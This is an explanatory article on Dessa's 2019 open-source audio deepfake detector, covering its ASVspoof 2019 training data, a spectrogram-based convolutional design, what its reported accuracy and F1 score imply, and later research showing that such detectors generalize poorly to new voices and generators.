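# Dessa's open-source audio deepfake detector of 2019

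## What Dessa released and how the detector works

Dessa's audio deepfake detector is a program that takes a short recording of speech and decides whether it is genuine human speech or fake. An audio deepfake is speech that machine learning has produced or altered to pass for a real person's voice. Dessa, a machine learning company in Toronto, published the program's code and a trained model in September 2019 so that anyone could run the detector or try to improve it. The fake class covers speech that software has generated from text or converted from one person's voice into another's.

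Dessa started in 2016 as DeepLearni.ng. According to BetaKit's *Toronto machine learning startup Dessa acquired by Square*, its founders, Stephen Piron, Eric Kin-Ho Lee, Vince Wong and Ragavan Thurairatnam, first built machine learning systems for big banks. They worked with Scotiabank on credit card payments in 2017 and raised $9 million the same year. The company became publicly known for clips it released in May 2019 of the comedian and podcaster Joe Rogan saying things he had never said. Its researchers claimed they could type any phrase and have the cloned voice speak it. Axios found the result "nearly true to life", whereas a synthetic Ellen DeGeneres from the month before had still sounded robotic. Dessa named the system behind the clips RealTalk and kept it private.

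The detector followed four months later, on 28 September 2019, and Axios' *Revenge of the deepfake detectives* was the first report of it. Google and its sister company Jigsaw had just released a large dataset of deepfake videos, and Siwei Lyu of SUNY Albany had released another. Other researchers could use those datasets to build their own detectors, whereas Dessa released a finished one.

On 7 February 2020, the American payments company Square (2020) announced that it had bought Dessa for an undisclosed price. Square wanted Dessa's engineers mainly for its own financial products, though it also mentioned the open-source detector and the growing use of deepfakes in fraud in the announcement. The team stayed in Toronto.

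### The training data

Dessa's detector learns to recognize fake speech from examples, so nobody at Dessa had to write down what fake speech sounds like. It processes thousands of clips already labeled as real or fake, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. What it can learn therefore depends heavily on the clips used to train it.

Dessa took its clips from ASVspoof 2019, a public dataset that speech researchers had built mainly to help protect automatic speaker verification, the technology a bank might use to check by telephone that a caller is who he claims to be. A forger can attack such a system with a fake voice. ASVspoof is a series of research contests, held every two years since 2015, for programs that catch these attacks. *ASVspoof 2019* (2019), the organisers' paper on that year's results, reports that 63 teams took part.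 The organisers also kept a secondary measure that scores a detector separately from the verification system, because they saw fake audio as a growing problem in general.

Dessa used only one of the dataset's two parts, "logical access" (LA). Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019) explain in *ASV spoof 2019* that this part models a remote user calling in on his own phone, where the attacker's fake speech reaches the verification system as a digital signal, without passing through a loudspeaker, a room or a microphone. The other part, "physical access", simulates someone playing a recording to a microphone, at a door for example. The genuine LA clips are just as clean as the fake ones. They come from 107 English speakers, 46 men and 61 women, whom an earlier project had recorded in a chamber built to suppress echoes. The organisers reduced these recordings to 16,000 samples per second. Phone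 calls and podcasts sound quite different from both the genuine and the fake clips.

To make the fakes, academic and industrial laboratories spent more than six months building 17 different systems. Wang and colleagues label them A01 to A19, since two of them appear twice. Six systems, A01 to A06, supplied all the fakes in the training and development parts of the dataset:

- A01, A02 and A03 are text-to-speech systems that use neural networks to predict the pitch and tone of the voice from text, and then a vocoder, a component that turns such a description into a sound wave. A01 uses WaveNet, itself a neural network. A02 and A03 use WORLD, a conventional vocoder.
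- A04 is also text-to-speech, but of an older type. It cuts recorded speech into small units and joins them in a new order, so that most of each clip is real human sound.
- A05 and A06 are voice-conversion systems, which start from a recording of someone else. A05 uses a neural network to strip the speaker's identity out of the speech and put another in. A06 splits the voice into a sound source and a filter, roughly the throat and the mouth, and swaps in the target speaker's filter.

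The third part of the dataset, used for evaluation, contains fakes from 13 systems. Two of them, A16 and A19, repeat the methods of A04 and A06. The other eleven appear nowhere else in the data. They include A10, which can imitate a speaker from a few seconds of audio, and A13, A14 and A15, which first generate speech in a stock voice and then convert it into the target's. Wang and colleagues kept these details from the contestants until the evaluation was over, because in practice a defender does not know which system a forger will use.

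The eleven new systems also generally differ in how they produce sound. Four of them (A08, A10, A12 and A15) generate the sound wave with a neural network, while only one of the six training systems, A01, does. Another new system, A07, runs its output through a neural filter meant to hide the remaining differences from natural speech. Human listeners could not tell some of the fakes in the dataset from real speech.

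Wang and colleagues give the following counts. The three parts share no speakers.

| Part | Speakers | Genuine clips | Fake clips | Systems behind the fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | 6 (A01–A06) |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | the same 6 |
| Evaluation | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | 13 (A07–A19), 11 of them new |

In every part of the dataset, fakes outnumber genuine clips by almost nine to one. Nearly all speech in ordinary life is genuine, which makes the detector's reported 85% accuracy harder to interpret.

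Dessa's *DeepFake Audio Detection Tutorial*, the main document on the detector, mentions a "train, validation and test set" but does not specify whether these are the dataset's three official parts. If they are, most of the fakes in Dessa's test came from systems that produced none of the fakes in the training set. If Dessa instead mixed the clips and split them again, the test was much easier.

### From audio file to verdict

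Dessa documented the detector's design only in outline. The tutorial shows that the input is a spectrogram, that the network is in a class (a unit of program code) named `Discriminator_Model` in the file `utils.py`, and that Dessa searched a range of settings for good ones. Ecosyste.ms, an index of public code, lists Dessa's one-line description of the project as "Using temporal convolution to detect Audio Deepfakes". The tutorial does not describe the number, order or size of the layers, which are defined in the code. The steps below fill the gaps with standard practice, and all the settings in the worked example are illustrations, not Dessa's.

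A four-second clip, for example, is stored as a .flac file, which compresses the sound without losing any of it. The file unpacks into a list of 64,000 numbers that trace the sound wave, at 16,000 samples per second.

A list like this is awkward to work with, since the same vowel from the same speaker can give very different numbers depending on where in the wave the recording begins. The usual remedy is to measure which frequencies are present. Doing that for the whole clip at once would blend all the syllables together, so the short-time Fourier transform does it for one brief window of sound after another. In slightly simplified notation, the formula in PyTorch's *torch.stft*, a documentation page of a widely used machine learning library, is

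$$X[\omega, m] = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} w[k]\; x[mH + k]\; e^{-2\pi i\,\omega k / N}$$

Here $x$ is the list of samples, $m$ is the window's index, $N$ is the window's length in samples, and $H$ is the hop, the distance from the start of one window to the start of the next. The weights $w[k]$ usually fade the window out at its edges. The last factor is a pure wave that completes $\omega$ cycles within the window. The products add up to a large value if the samples rise and fall in step with that wave, and mostly cancel otherwise.

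Each $X[\omega, m]$ is a complex number, which holds both the strength of a frequency and its phase, the point in its cycle at which the wave begins. A spectrogram normally keeps just the strength:

$$S[\omega, m] = |X[\omega, m]|^2$$

Most systems then take the logarithm of the energy, because it differs by a factor of many thousands between loud and quiet speech sounds. The result is a grid of time against frequency that can be viewed as a picture.

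The size of the grid depends on the window and the hop. With a window of 1,024 samples (64 milliseconds) and a hop of 256 (16 milliseconds), the transform gives $1024/2 + 1 = 513$ frequencies, spaced 15.6 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz. If the program pads the clip at both ends so that the first window is centred on the first sample, there are $1 + 64000/256 = 251$ windows. The spectrogram is then 513 by 251, or 128,763 numbers.

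A shorter window of 256 samples, with a hop of 64, would give 129 frequencies and 1,001 windows for the same clip. The total is nearly the same, but there is more detail in time and less in frequency. This affects which flaws in a fake stand out. Short windows help reveal a bad join between two fragments of speech, which lasts only a few milliseconds, while a slightly wrong pitch shows up best when the frequencies are finely divided. Dessa's tutorial does not specify its window, its hop, or whether the spectrograms use the mel scale, a common variant that merges high frequencies into broader bands, much as human hearing does.

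Next comes the temporal convolution. Keras' *Conv1D layer*, a page from another library's documentation, gives "temporal convolution" as an example of a one-dimensional convolution layer, and that is the ordinary meaning of the phrase. Such a layer has a set of filters. Each filter is a small grid of learned weights that covers every frequency but only a few neighbouring windows, and the layer slides it along the clip from start to end. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds up the products. Written out for a spectrogram, the formula in PyTorch's *Conv1d* becomes

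$$y_j[t] = b_j + \sum_{f} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} W_j[f, k]\; S[f, t + k]$$

where $W_j$ holds the weights of filter $j$, $b_j$ is a constant that the network also learns, $K$ is the number of windows the filter spans, and the first sum runs over all frequencies $f$.

Suppose, for example, that a filter spans two windows, covers only one frequency, and has the weights −1 and +1. If the energy at that frequency is 3, 3, 8, 8 over four successive windows, the filter's output is 0, 5, 0, where the 5 marks the jump in energy. Real speech is full of jumps, so this filter alone would be useless for catching fakes. But training can produce filters that respond to a jump in many frequencies at once, or to energy that is steadier than a human voice could keep it, and it keeps whatever helps to separate real speech from fake.

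In the four-second example, a filter that spans five windows has $513 \times 5 = 2{,}565$ weights and covers 128 milliseconds of sound, about the length of a short syllable. It fits into the clip at $251 - 5 + 1 = 247$ positions. A layer with 64 such filters turns the 513-by-251 spectrogram into a 64-by-247 grid, in which each row records where in the clip one pattern occurred and how strongly. A second layer of the same kind can take this grid as input. Its filters span nine of the original windows, or 192 milliseconds, and detect combinations of the first layer's patterns. To cover longer stretches, designers can also leave gaps between the windows a filter uses, a technique called dilation. Networks that stack many dilated layers are often called temporal convolutional networks, and Dessa's one-line description would fit one of those as well as a stack of ordinary convolutional layers.

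After the last convolution the network has to get from a grid to a single answer. Typically it averages each row over time, so that clips of any length yield the same number of values, and then combines those values in a weighted sum $z$. A final formula squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

During training, the program compares this score with the correct answer, 1 for a fake clip and 0 for a genuine one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole training set.

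Someone has to pick a threshold to turn the score into a verdict. If $z$ is 1.2, the score is about 0.77, so the detector labels the clip fake at a threshold of 0.5 but genuine at 0.8. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine clips. The ASVspoof contests deliberately leave the threshold open. Contestants submit scores, and the organisers compare them with the true classes. Dessa's tutorial gives no threshold. The usual default is 0.5, but the right value depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed fake.

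The documented search was over hyperparameters, the settings that training itself does not choose. Typical examples are the number of filters, their width and the size of each adjustment made during training. Practitioners usually choose them by training many versions of the network with different combinations and keeping the one that does best on the validation set. Dessa put the values it had searched over in `constants.py` and invited users to replace them.

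### What a user received and needed

The code was under two megabytes in the Ecosyste.ms listing because the pre-trained model and the ASVspoof clips, which Dessa had already converted to spectrograms, were stored elsewhere. A script, `download_data.sh`, downloaded them from Amazon's storage service. The package also included two example clips, one genuine and one fake. It did not include RealTalk, although Dessa had also measured the detector's performance on RealTalk's output.

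Users of the package could train and test a new model with `main.py` or search over hyperparameters with `submit_jobs.py`. To check a suspicious recording, they could copy it into a folder and run `inference.py`, which applied the pre-trained model and printed its predictions. According to the tutorial, the script also printed the model's accuracy on the user's files and listed which ones it got right and wrong. This is only possible if the user already knows which recordings are fake, yet the folder was named "unlabeled". This small inconsistency suggests that Dessa was thinking more of developers running tests than of, for example, a journalist with a leaked recording.

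Dessa asked for at least 32 gigabytes of memory and a GPU, the type of processor that does most machine learning work, and made no exception for people who only wanted to check a clip. The tutorial doesn't include a reason for the memory figure, but it may well be the size of the training set. At the illustrative settings above, and with every clip four seconds long, the 25,380 spectrograms in the official training set would fill about 13 gigabytes if the program held them all in memory at once.

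Users also had to install Foundations Atlas, Dessa's platform for running and tracking machine learning experiments. It queued training runs, recorded the settings and results of each, and showed them on a browser dashboard. Atlas was free, and it gave Dessa a reason of its own to publish the detector. According to Dessa's *Quick Start Guide*, installation took three minutes and required Docker (a program that runs software in sealed-off containers), a recent version of Python and five gigabytes of disk space. The detector's configuration file still contained the location of the data on one of Dessa's machines, which each user had to replace by hand with the right folder.

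None of this was difficult for a machine learning engineer, and the tutorial allowed 30 minutes for all of it. Anyone else would probably have given up at the command line. Dessa called the model a "simple baseline" to get people started. In September 2019 the release was also less open than it looked, because the detector's code was public but the code for Atlas, the platform it ran on, was not. Dessa had first offered Atlas for download in July 2019. Dessa's *Open sourcing Atlas* (2020) announced the release of the platform's source code, about a month after the company's sale to Square.

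## What the reported accuracy means

In its tutorial, Dessa describes the detector's pre-trained model as a "simple baseline model" that reaches 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.58 on the test set. Dessa doesn't explain which class the F1 score is for, or how many clips of each kind the model got wrong. The launch report by Axios contains no accuracy figure. Readers can still infer a good deal from Dessa's two figures together, because few patterns of error could produce both.

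### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of all clips that a detector labels correctly. The other three measures are calculated for one class at a time. Suppose a test has 100 clips, 10 genuine and 90 fake, and the detector calls 12 clips genuine and is right about 6 of them. It has made 10 errors (6 fakes accepted and 4 genuine clips rejected), so its accuracy is 90%.

For the genuine class, recall is the share of genuine clips that the detector recognised, 6 out of 10. Precision is the share of its "genuine" verdicts that were right, 6 out of 12. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

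$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{2c + E}$$

In the second form, $c$ is the number of clips of the chosen class that the detector got right, and $E$ is the total number of errors. Here the score is 12/22, or 0.55.

Calculating F1 for the fake class gives a very different score from the same verdicts. The detector caught 84 of the 90 fakes and made 10 errors in total, so its F1 score is 168/178, or 0.94. Some developers report the average of the two classes' F1 scores, which would be 0.74. A score of "0.58" is therefore ambiguous unless the report states how it was calculated.

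### Why 85% is a weak score on this test

The evaluation part of ASVspoof 2019 LA has 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 fake ones, so a program that answered "fake" every time would be 89.7% accurate. If Dessa tested on this set, its model scored almost five points lower than that, and Dessa could have matched the program by lowering the model's threshold until every clip counted as fake.

But the model had learned something, since its F1 score of 0.58 is higher than that of the always-fake program. That program never recognises a genuine clip, so its F1 score is 0 for genuine speech and 0.47 averaged over both classes. F1 is therefore more informative than accuracy here. *Toward Noise-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) treats accuracy as only a coarse indicator, partly because it depends so much on the balance of the classes.

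Even if Dessa mixed the clips and split them again, the result would be much the same, since genuine clips make up just over 10% of every part of the dataset. But a test set with equal numbers of genuine and fake clips could not have produced Dessa's figures, because an accuracy of 85% would then give an F1 score above 0.8 for either class.

### What the two figures imply together

In *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, Fazekas and Kovács (2023) describe a way to work backwards from published scores. Given the size of each class, they check every possible combination of right and wrong verdicts and keep those whose scores would round to the published figures. They designed the method to expose impossible results, but it can also narrow down what a vague result means.

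Applying the same idea to Dessa's figures gives an inference that nothing Dessa has published confirms. It assumes that the test set was the LA evaluation part, that each clip counted once, and that Dessa calculated both scores over the whole set instead of averaging them over smaller batches.

An accuracy of 85% means about 10,690 errors. If the F1 score is for genuine speech, the formula gives

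$$0.58 = \frac{2c}{2c + 10{,}686} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c \approx 7{,}378$$

An accuracy of 85% and an F1 score of 0.58 cannot both be exact, because together they would mean that the model recognised 23 more genuine clips than the test set contains. If they are rounded, the accuracy lies between 84.5% and 85.5% and the F1 score between 0.575 and 0.585. Within those limits, the model recognised between 95% and 100% of the genuine clips, and almost all its errors were fakes that it classified as genuine. If it recognised every genuine clip, it also accepted about 10,650 fakes, or one in six, and only about 41% of its "genuine" verdicts would have been correct.

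The result is almost the reverse if Dessa averaged F1 over both classes. The model would then have recognised only about 1,720 genuine clips (23%) and rejected the other 5,640 or so as fake, while passing about 5,050 fakes (8%) as genuine. The F1 scores would be roughly 0.24 for genuine speech and 0.92 for fakes. Allowing for rounding, the model would have recognised 21% to 26% of genuine clips and passed 7% to 9% of fakes.

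Under these assumptions, the reported score cannot be an F1 score for the fake class alone. Even if all 10,690 errors were missed fakes, the model would have caught more than 53,000 others, and its F1 score for that class would exceed 0.9. An average weighted by class size would also be too high, at 0.82 or more.

Dessa's documentation does not make clear whether 0.58 is the score for genuine speech or the average, and there is some evidence for each. In *SoK*, a review of deepfake datasets, Layton, Tucker and colleagues point out that ASVspoof treats genuine speech as the "positive" class, the one that precision and recall normally describe. If Dessa kept that convention, its F1 score is for genuine speech. The error pattern would also make sense, because a detector that has learned the flaws of six fake-speech systems may miss the output of a few new ones entirely. If the 13 systems in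 the evaluation part contributed equally, 10,650 missed fakes is a little more than the output of two systems.

On the other hand, a detector trained on nine fakes for every genuine clip may learn to label clips as fake too often, as the average would imply. Layton and colleagues trained a public detector called RawNet2 on data with about that ratio and tested it on almost 150,000 genuine recordings. It correctly labelled only 45.6% of them. After they added enough genuine speech to reduce fakes to a quarter of the training data, it correctly labelled 99.9%. The new ratio may not explain the whole improvement, because the added speech and the test recordings both came partly from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

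### When fakes are rare

The difference between the two interpretations matters most when the detector is used outside the laboratory. Suppose someone runs it on 10,000 clips, 100 of them fake, and it misclassifies real and fake clips at the same rates as in Dessa's test. The table compares its results with those of two programs that each give every clip the same answer.

| | Fakes caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 genuine clips) | Accuracy |
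|---|---|---|---|
| Dessa's model, if F1 is for genuine speech | 83–84 | 0 to about 500 | 95% to 99.8% |
| Dessa's model, if F1 is the average | about 92 | about 7,600 | about 24% |
| Always "fake" | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Always "genuine" | 0 | 0 | 99% |

If the F1 score is for genuine speech, the detector might be useful for screening. A person would have to check at most about 580 alarms to find more than four fifths of the fakes. The number of false alarms could vary widely only because of rounding. On a test with many fakes, a model that recognised 95% of genuine clips would have nearly the same F1 score as one that recognised 100%, but in screening, most of the first model's alarms would be false and none of the second's would be.

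If the F1 score is the average, the detector would catch a few more fakes, but only about one in 80 of its alarms would be real, so it would be unusable for checking ordinary recordings. Yet both versions of the detector score 85% on the ASVspoof clips.

Even much stronger detectors have this problem. Layton and colleagues also tested one that had the best published result they knew of on a later ASVspoof dataset. It caught 99.9% of the fakes in that dataset but flagged 26.9% of the genuine clips. They calculated that in a typical call centre, only one of every 333 alarms would be for a real deepfake. They blame datasets made up mostly of fakes.

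### How the detector compares with the 2019 contest entries

The ASVspoof contest used the same data as Dessa's model, but its organisers did not rate detectors by accuracy, so its results can't be compared directly with Dessa's figure. The most relevant of their measures is the equal error rate (EER). They set the detector's threshold so that the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine clips it rejects. That share is the EER, and a lower one is better.

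The organisers supplied two simple baseline detectors, which used statistical models of the sound spectrum and no neural networks. Wang and colleagues report EERs of 9.57% and 8.09% for them on the evaluation part. Their EERs were 0.43% and 2.71% on the development part, where all the fakes come from systems that also supplied the training data. Most of the added difficulty came from a few of the new systems. For example, the first baseline had an EER of 26.15% on fakes from A13 but made no errors on those from A07.

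The best contestants did much better. The organisers' 2021 analysis, which has the same title as their first report, *ASVspoof 2019*, separates entries that used a single model from those that combined several. Among the five leading single models, the lowest EER was 4.04%. The one whose design seems closest to Dessa's detector used one-dimensional convolutions over mel spectrograms and had an EER of 7.01%. It was ineffective against A17, a voice-conversion system that most entries had trouble detecting. The winning entry combined seven neural networks and had an EER of 0.22%, compared with 1.86% and 2.64% for the next two.

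That result has held up well. In *Spooftral*, Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2026) adapted a large audio-language model, which takes both speech and text as input, to detect fakes. The adapted model had an EER of 0.41% on the same clips.

Accuracies calculated from these rates can't be fairly compared with Dessa's. At the threshold that defines the EER, a detector makes the same proportion of errors on both classes, so its accuracy is 100% minus the EER whatever the mix of clips. This gives the better baseline an accuracy of 91.9%, against 85% for Dessa's model. But the organisers find that threshold by looking at the correct answers for the test set. Dessa's accuracy comes from a single threshold, and nothing in its documentation suggests that Dessa chose it to suit the test.

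A user doesn't know which clips are fake and has to set the threshold in advance. For this reason, *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing detectors, reports accuracy at one fixed threshold as its main measure. Zhou and Wang (2026) found in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that a detector with an EER of 0.21% on LA clips rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech in another collection when they kept the threshold from LA.

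An EER also doesn't show which kind of errors a detector makes in use. Layton and colleagues compared two detectors with similar EERs, 25.5% and 22.9%. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the first caught 44.2% of fakes and wrongly flagged 8.8% of genuine clips, while the second caught 94.7% of fakes and wrongly flagged 41.7% of genuine clips. The choice of threshold matters just as much. When the researchers raised RawNet2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.99, its false alarm rate fell from 36.2% to about 1%, but the share of fakes it caught fell from 95.9% to 53%.

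Dessa published no EER, but the error patterns worked out above limit what it could have been. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so the EER, where the two are equal, must lie between them. If the F1 score is for genuine speech, the model's EER was at most 17%, and it could have been better or worse than the contest's baselines. If the score is the average, the EER was at least 7%, which would make the model at best slightly better than the stronger baseline and far behind the leading entries. That would not be surprising, since Dessa offered the model as a starting point.

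### The missing RealTalk result

Dessa's tutorial mentions the test on speech from RealTalk, the company's voice-cloning system, just before it introduces the pre-trained model, but gives no result. It also does not specify how many clips Dessa used, whose voices they imitated, or whether the training data included any RealTalk speech.

The more serious gap in the documentation is the lack of a published result on RealTalk, the system Dessa used to make its fake Joe Rogan voice. Ragavan Thurairatnam, one of Dessa's founders, told Axios that the company felt a responsibility to release an antidote after making that voice. A RealTalk result would have shown whether the detector could recognise the voice as fake, and it would have been the only published figure for the detector's performance on speech from outside the ASVspoof dataset. Outsiders could download the model and repeat the ASVspoof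 test, but they couldn't do the same with RealTalk because Dessa kept the system private. At most, they could have tried the detector on the Rogan clips that Dessa had released.

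## How detectors trained on this data handle new voices

Nobody outside Dessa appears to have published a test of its detector, on RealTalk's voices or any others. The evidence on how it would handle new voices comes from similar detectors trained on the same ASVspoof 2019 LA clips. Most of these worked well on the dataset's own test clips but far worse on speech from elsewhere, with speakers, generators and recording conditions missing from their training data. Dessa later released a second detector, for faces in video, under the title "Towards deepfake detection that actually works", which suggests that it knew how often detectors fail outside the laboratory.

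### Why detectors fail on new voices

One cause is that a detector learns the traces of the generators in its training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Fake Speech Detection*, a paper for the 2026 NDSS security conference, explain where such traces come from. Many generators first produce a spectrogram, which lacks phase, so the vocoder has to estimate the phase. Its errors matter most at high frequencies. Developers also tend to train generators to minimise the total difference from real speech. Loud sounds dominate that total, so faint detail is less accurate.

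These errors differ between generators, so a detector trained on one generator's errors may miss another's. Liu and colleagues measured this on WaveFake, a dataset whose fakes come from seven vocoders. A small convolutional network had an EER of 0.2% when trained on all seven. They then left one vocoder at a time out of the training data and tested the network on it. The EER was 0.9% for Parallel WaveGAN but 44.1% for one version of MelGAN, even though the training data still included three other versions of MelGAN.

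The other cause is that a detector learns incidental patterns in its training data. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine ASVspoof clips tend to begin and end with longer silences than the fakes. Developers usually trim the silence from the recordings they use to train text-to-speech systems, so the systems produce little of it. The researchers gave a small neural network only the length of each clip's opening silence, and it reached up to 85% accuracy and an EER of 15.1%. The match with Dessa's accuracy is probably a coincidence, but the result shows that such a figure is weak evidence that a detector can recognise fake speech.

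Full detectors also relied on the silences. When Müller and colleagues trimmed them from all the clips, the equal error rate (EER) of a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) rose from 5.9% to 27.2%, and that of RawNet2 rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. When they trained another network on the original clips and tested it on trimmed ones, its EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%. Trimming may have removed some real evidence, because the silence in a real recording contains faint noise from the room and the microphone that a generator may fail to imitate. But the length of the silence depends only on how people prepared the data. If Dessa left the silences in its spectrograms, its model could have learned to rely on them too.

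In *Is synthetic voice detection research going into the right direction?*, Borzì, Giudice and colleagues found another shortcut in the bit rate, the amount of data a compressed file uses per second of sound. Only 516 of 12,483 genuine clips had a bit rate above 160,000, compared with 4,883 of the 4,914 fakes from the system A13. Silence compresses well, so differences in silence may partly explain this gap.

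Their overall result is much weaker than it looks. A classifier that used bit rate and other simple measurements was 89.7% accurate, no better than a program that labels every clip fake. They also report an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, but they calculated it as half the total error rate, and the same program would match it. A more informative figure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. Guessing gives 50%, and their classifier reached 63.2%. Simple measurements can therefore identify fakes from some of the generators in the dataset almost perfectly, but not fakes across the whole dataset.

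### The first results on internet recordings

Until 2022, researchers had tested these detectors almost entirely on ASVspoof data. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022) rebuilt twelve published designs, trained them on the training and development parts of ASVspoof 2019 LA, and tested them on a new collection called In-the-Wild. It contains 37.9 hours of audio of 58 English-speaking politicians and celebrities, of which 17.2 hours are fake. The fakes came from 219 online recordings openly presented as deepfakes. For each speaker, the researchers also looked for genuine speech with a similar style and background noise.

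Error rates typically rose by 200% to 1,000%. RawGAT-ST, the best design on ASVspoof, went from an equal error rate (EER) of 1.2% to about 37%. RawNet2 did best on the new recordings, with an EER of 33.9%. Many of the designs that used spectrograms had EERs above 50%, which is worse than guessing, because they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. *Enhancing Generalization in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024) reports EERs of 57% and 47% on In-the-Wild for two other networks trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA.

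Müller and colleagues added the evaluation part of ASVspoof, which includes audio from eleven new generators, to RawNet2's training data, but the model's EER on In-the-Wild stayed at about 33%. They point out that all three parts of ASVspoof come from one collection of studio recordings.

They also compared three kinds of spectrogram. On the ASVspoof clips, mel spectrograms always did worse than at least one of the other two kinds. Replacing them with constant-Q spectrograms, which space frequencies like musical notes, improved performance by 37% on average. But no kind was good enough for the internet recordings, where the eight spectrogram-based designs had an average EER of about 56% with constant-Q and 68% with mel on full-length clips.

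### The closest comparison to Dessa's detector

The most relevant recent test used small convolutional networks much like the one Dessa describes. In *The Generalization Gap*, García Martínez-Echevarría, Palacios and colleagues (2026) trained three residual networks on ASVspoof 2019 LA, each with about 300,000 weights. One took spectrograms as input, and the other two took cepstral coefficients, a compressed summary of the spectrum. A fourth, much larger network used a "one-class" method, which focuses on what genuine speech has in common and treats anything else as suspect. About 97% of the clips under two seconds in the original training data were fake, so the researchers kept only clips of two to four seconds to limit shortcuts such as clip length.

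The three small networks were 80% to 84% accurate on the evaluation clips, with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.62 for genuine speech. Dessa's similar results, 85% and 0.58, are some evidence that its F1 score was also for genuine speech. The kinds of errors are also consistent with this. The published rates imply that the spectrogram network recognised about 98% of genuine clips and missed about 23% of fakes. It caught around 5% of the fakes from A17 but nearly all of those from A07 to A16. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers weighted errors on genuine clips nine times as heavily during training, and Dessa may not have.

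They then tested all four networks on SONAR, a collection of 2,274 genuine clips and 6,803 fakes from nine newer generators, including OpenAI's text-to-speech system and Microsoft's VALL-E. The last column of the table shows the average of each network's accuracy on fakes and its accuracy on genuine clips, so guessing would give 50%.

| Input to the network | Accuracy on ASVspoof | SONAR fakes missed | SONAR genuine clips flagged | Balanced accuracy on SONAR |
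|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 79.7% | 78.5% | 22.1% | 49.7% |
| Mel-frequency coefficients | 84.2% | 58.9% | 43.1% | 49.0% |
| Constant-Q coefficients | 83.3% | 18.4% | 83.4% | 49.1% |
| Linear-frequency coefficients, one-class | 93.5% | 9.8% | 87.5% | 51.3% |

None of the four detectors could tell the new fakes from real speech. The spectrogram network classified most clips as genuine, and the one-class network classified most as fake. Moving the threshold would not have fixed this, since their AUCs were only 0.50 to 0.57. The genuine clips in SONAR also differ from those in ASVspoof, so the effect of the new generators can't be separated from that of the new recording conditions. Users of Dessa's detector would face both changes, and because its ASVspoof scores were so similar to those of the four, it would probably do about as badly.

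### Larger detectors and newer generators

Stronger detectors with the same training data have failed in much the same way. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024, on social media or on the checking site TrueMedia.org. They tested three public detectors that had AUCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on the ASVspoof 2019 LA evaluation clips. On the new recordings, the AUCs were 0.53 for RawNet2, 0.43 for the graph-based network AASIST, and 0.58 for a detector built on a pre-trained speech model. The collection is harder than everyday audio because users often submitted recordings they couldn't judge.

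A mixed collection like this doesn't show which generators cause the trouble. Mao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors, all trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, against 17 generators one at a time in *Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race*. For the generators that were vocoders, the researchers turned genuine audiobook readings into spectrograms and used the vocoder to turn the spectrograms back into sound. The genuine and fake versions therefore had the same speaker, words and room, and differed only in the traces left by the vocoder.

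Newer speech synthesizers leave traces that are much harder to find. The best detector had an equal error rate (EER) as low as 0.57% on early vocoders such as MelGAN, but the best of the eight detectors had an EER of 25.9% on the newer BigVGAN. Recent complete text-to-speech systems were just as difficult. The lowest EER was 24.3% for Matcha-TTS, which gradually transforms random noise into speech, and 24.9% for MaskGCT, which generates the codes of a neural audio compressor. One detector, RawNet2, had an EER of 62.4% on MaskGCT.

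The detectors also failed on different generators from each other. XLSR-SLS had an equal error rate (EER) of 2.6% on FastSpeech 2 but 44.3% on Grad-TTS, while XLSR-Conformer had 26.7% on FastSpeech 2 and 2.3% on Grad-TTS. Yet both detectors use the same pre-trained speech model and training data, and both generators used the same vocoder. A good result on one new voice is therefore weak evidence about the next, so even a published RealTalk result would have been little help in predicting how Dessa's detector handles other cloned voices.

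In *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models*, Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) found similar unevenness with three text-to-speech systems that they date to 2024 and 2025. They work for UncovAI and report near-perfect results for the company's own proprietary detector.

### What has improved the results

The largest gains have come from pre-trained speech models. A model such as Meta's wav2vec 2.0 learns the general structure of speech from a large amount of unlabelled audio, and developers then train a classifier on top of it to detect fakes. *A robust audio deepfake detection system via multi-view feature* (2024) compared different inputs for detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019. The equal error rate on the In-the-Wild dataset was 50.6% with mel spectrograms and 27.5% with features from HuBERT, another pre-trained model.

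*DeepFense* (El Kheir, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports equal error rates (EERs) of 7.0% to 7.7% on the same recordings, down from 33.9% in 2022. Its detectors used wav2vec 2.0, a pre-trained speech model, and ASVspoof 2019 was again the only labelled training data. But the same detectors had EERs of 34% to 36% on CodecFake, a dataset of fakes made with neural audio compressors. Pre-training seems to help much more with unfamiliar recording conditions than with new kinds of generator.

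In the main experiment for DeepFense, a public toolkit with 456 trained models, El Kheir and colleagues combined four pre-trained models, four classifiers and six training sets into 96 detectors and tested each on 13 datasets. The average equal error rate ranged from 25.5% to 33.6% depending on the pre-trained model, but only from 30.3% to 31.1% depending on the classifier. Users who searched for better network settings, as Dessa suggested, would probably have gained more from a different input or better training data.

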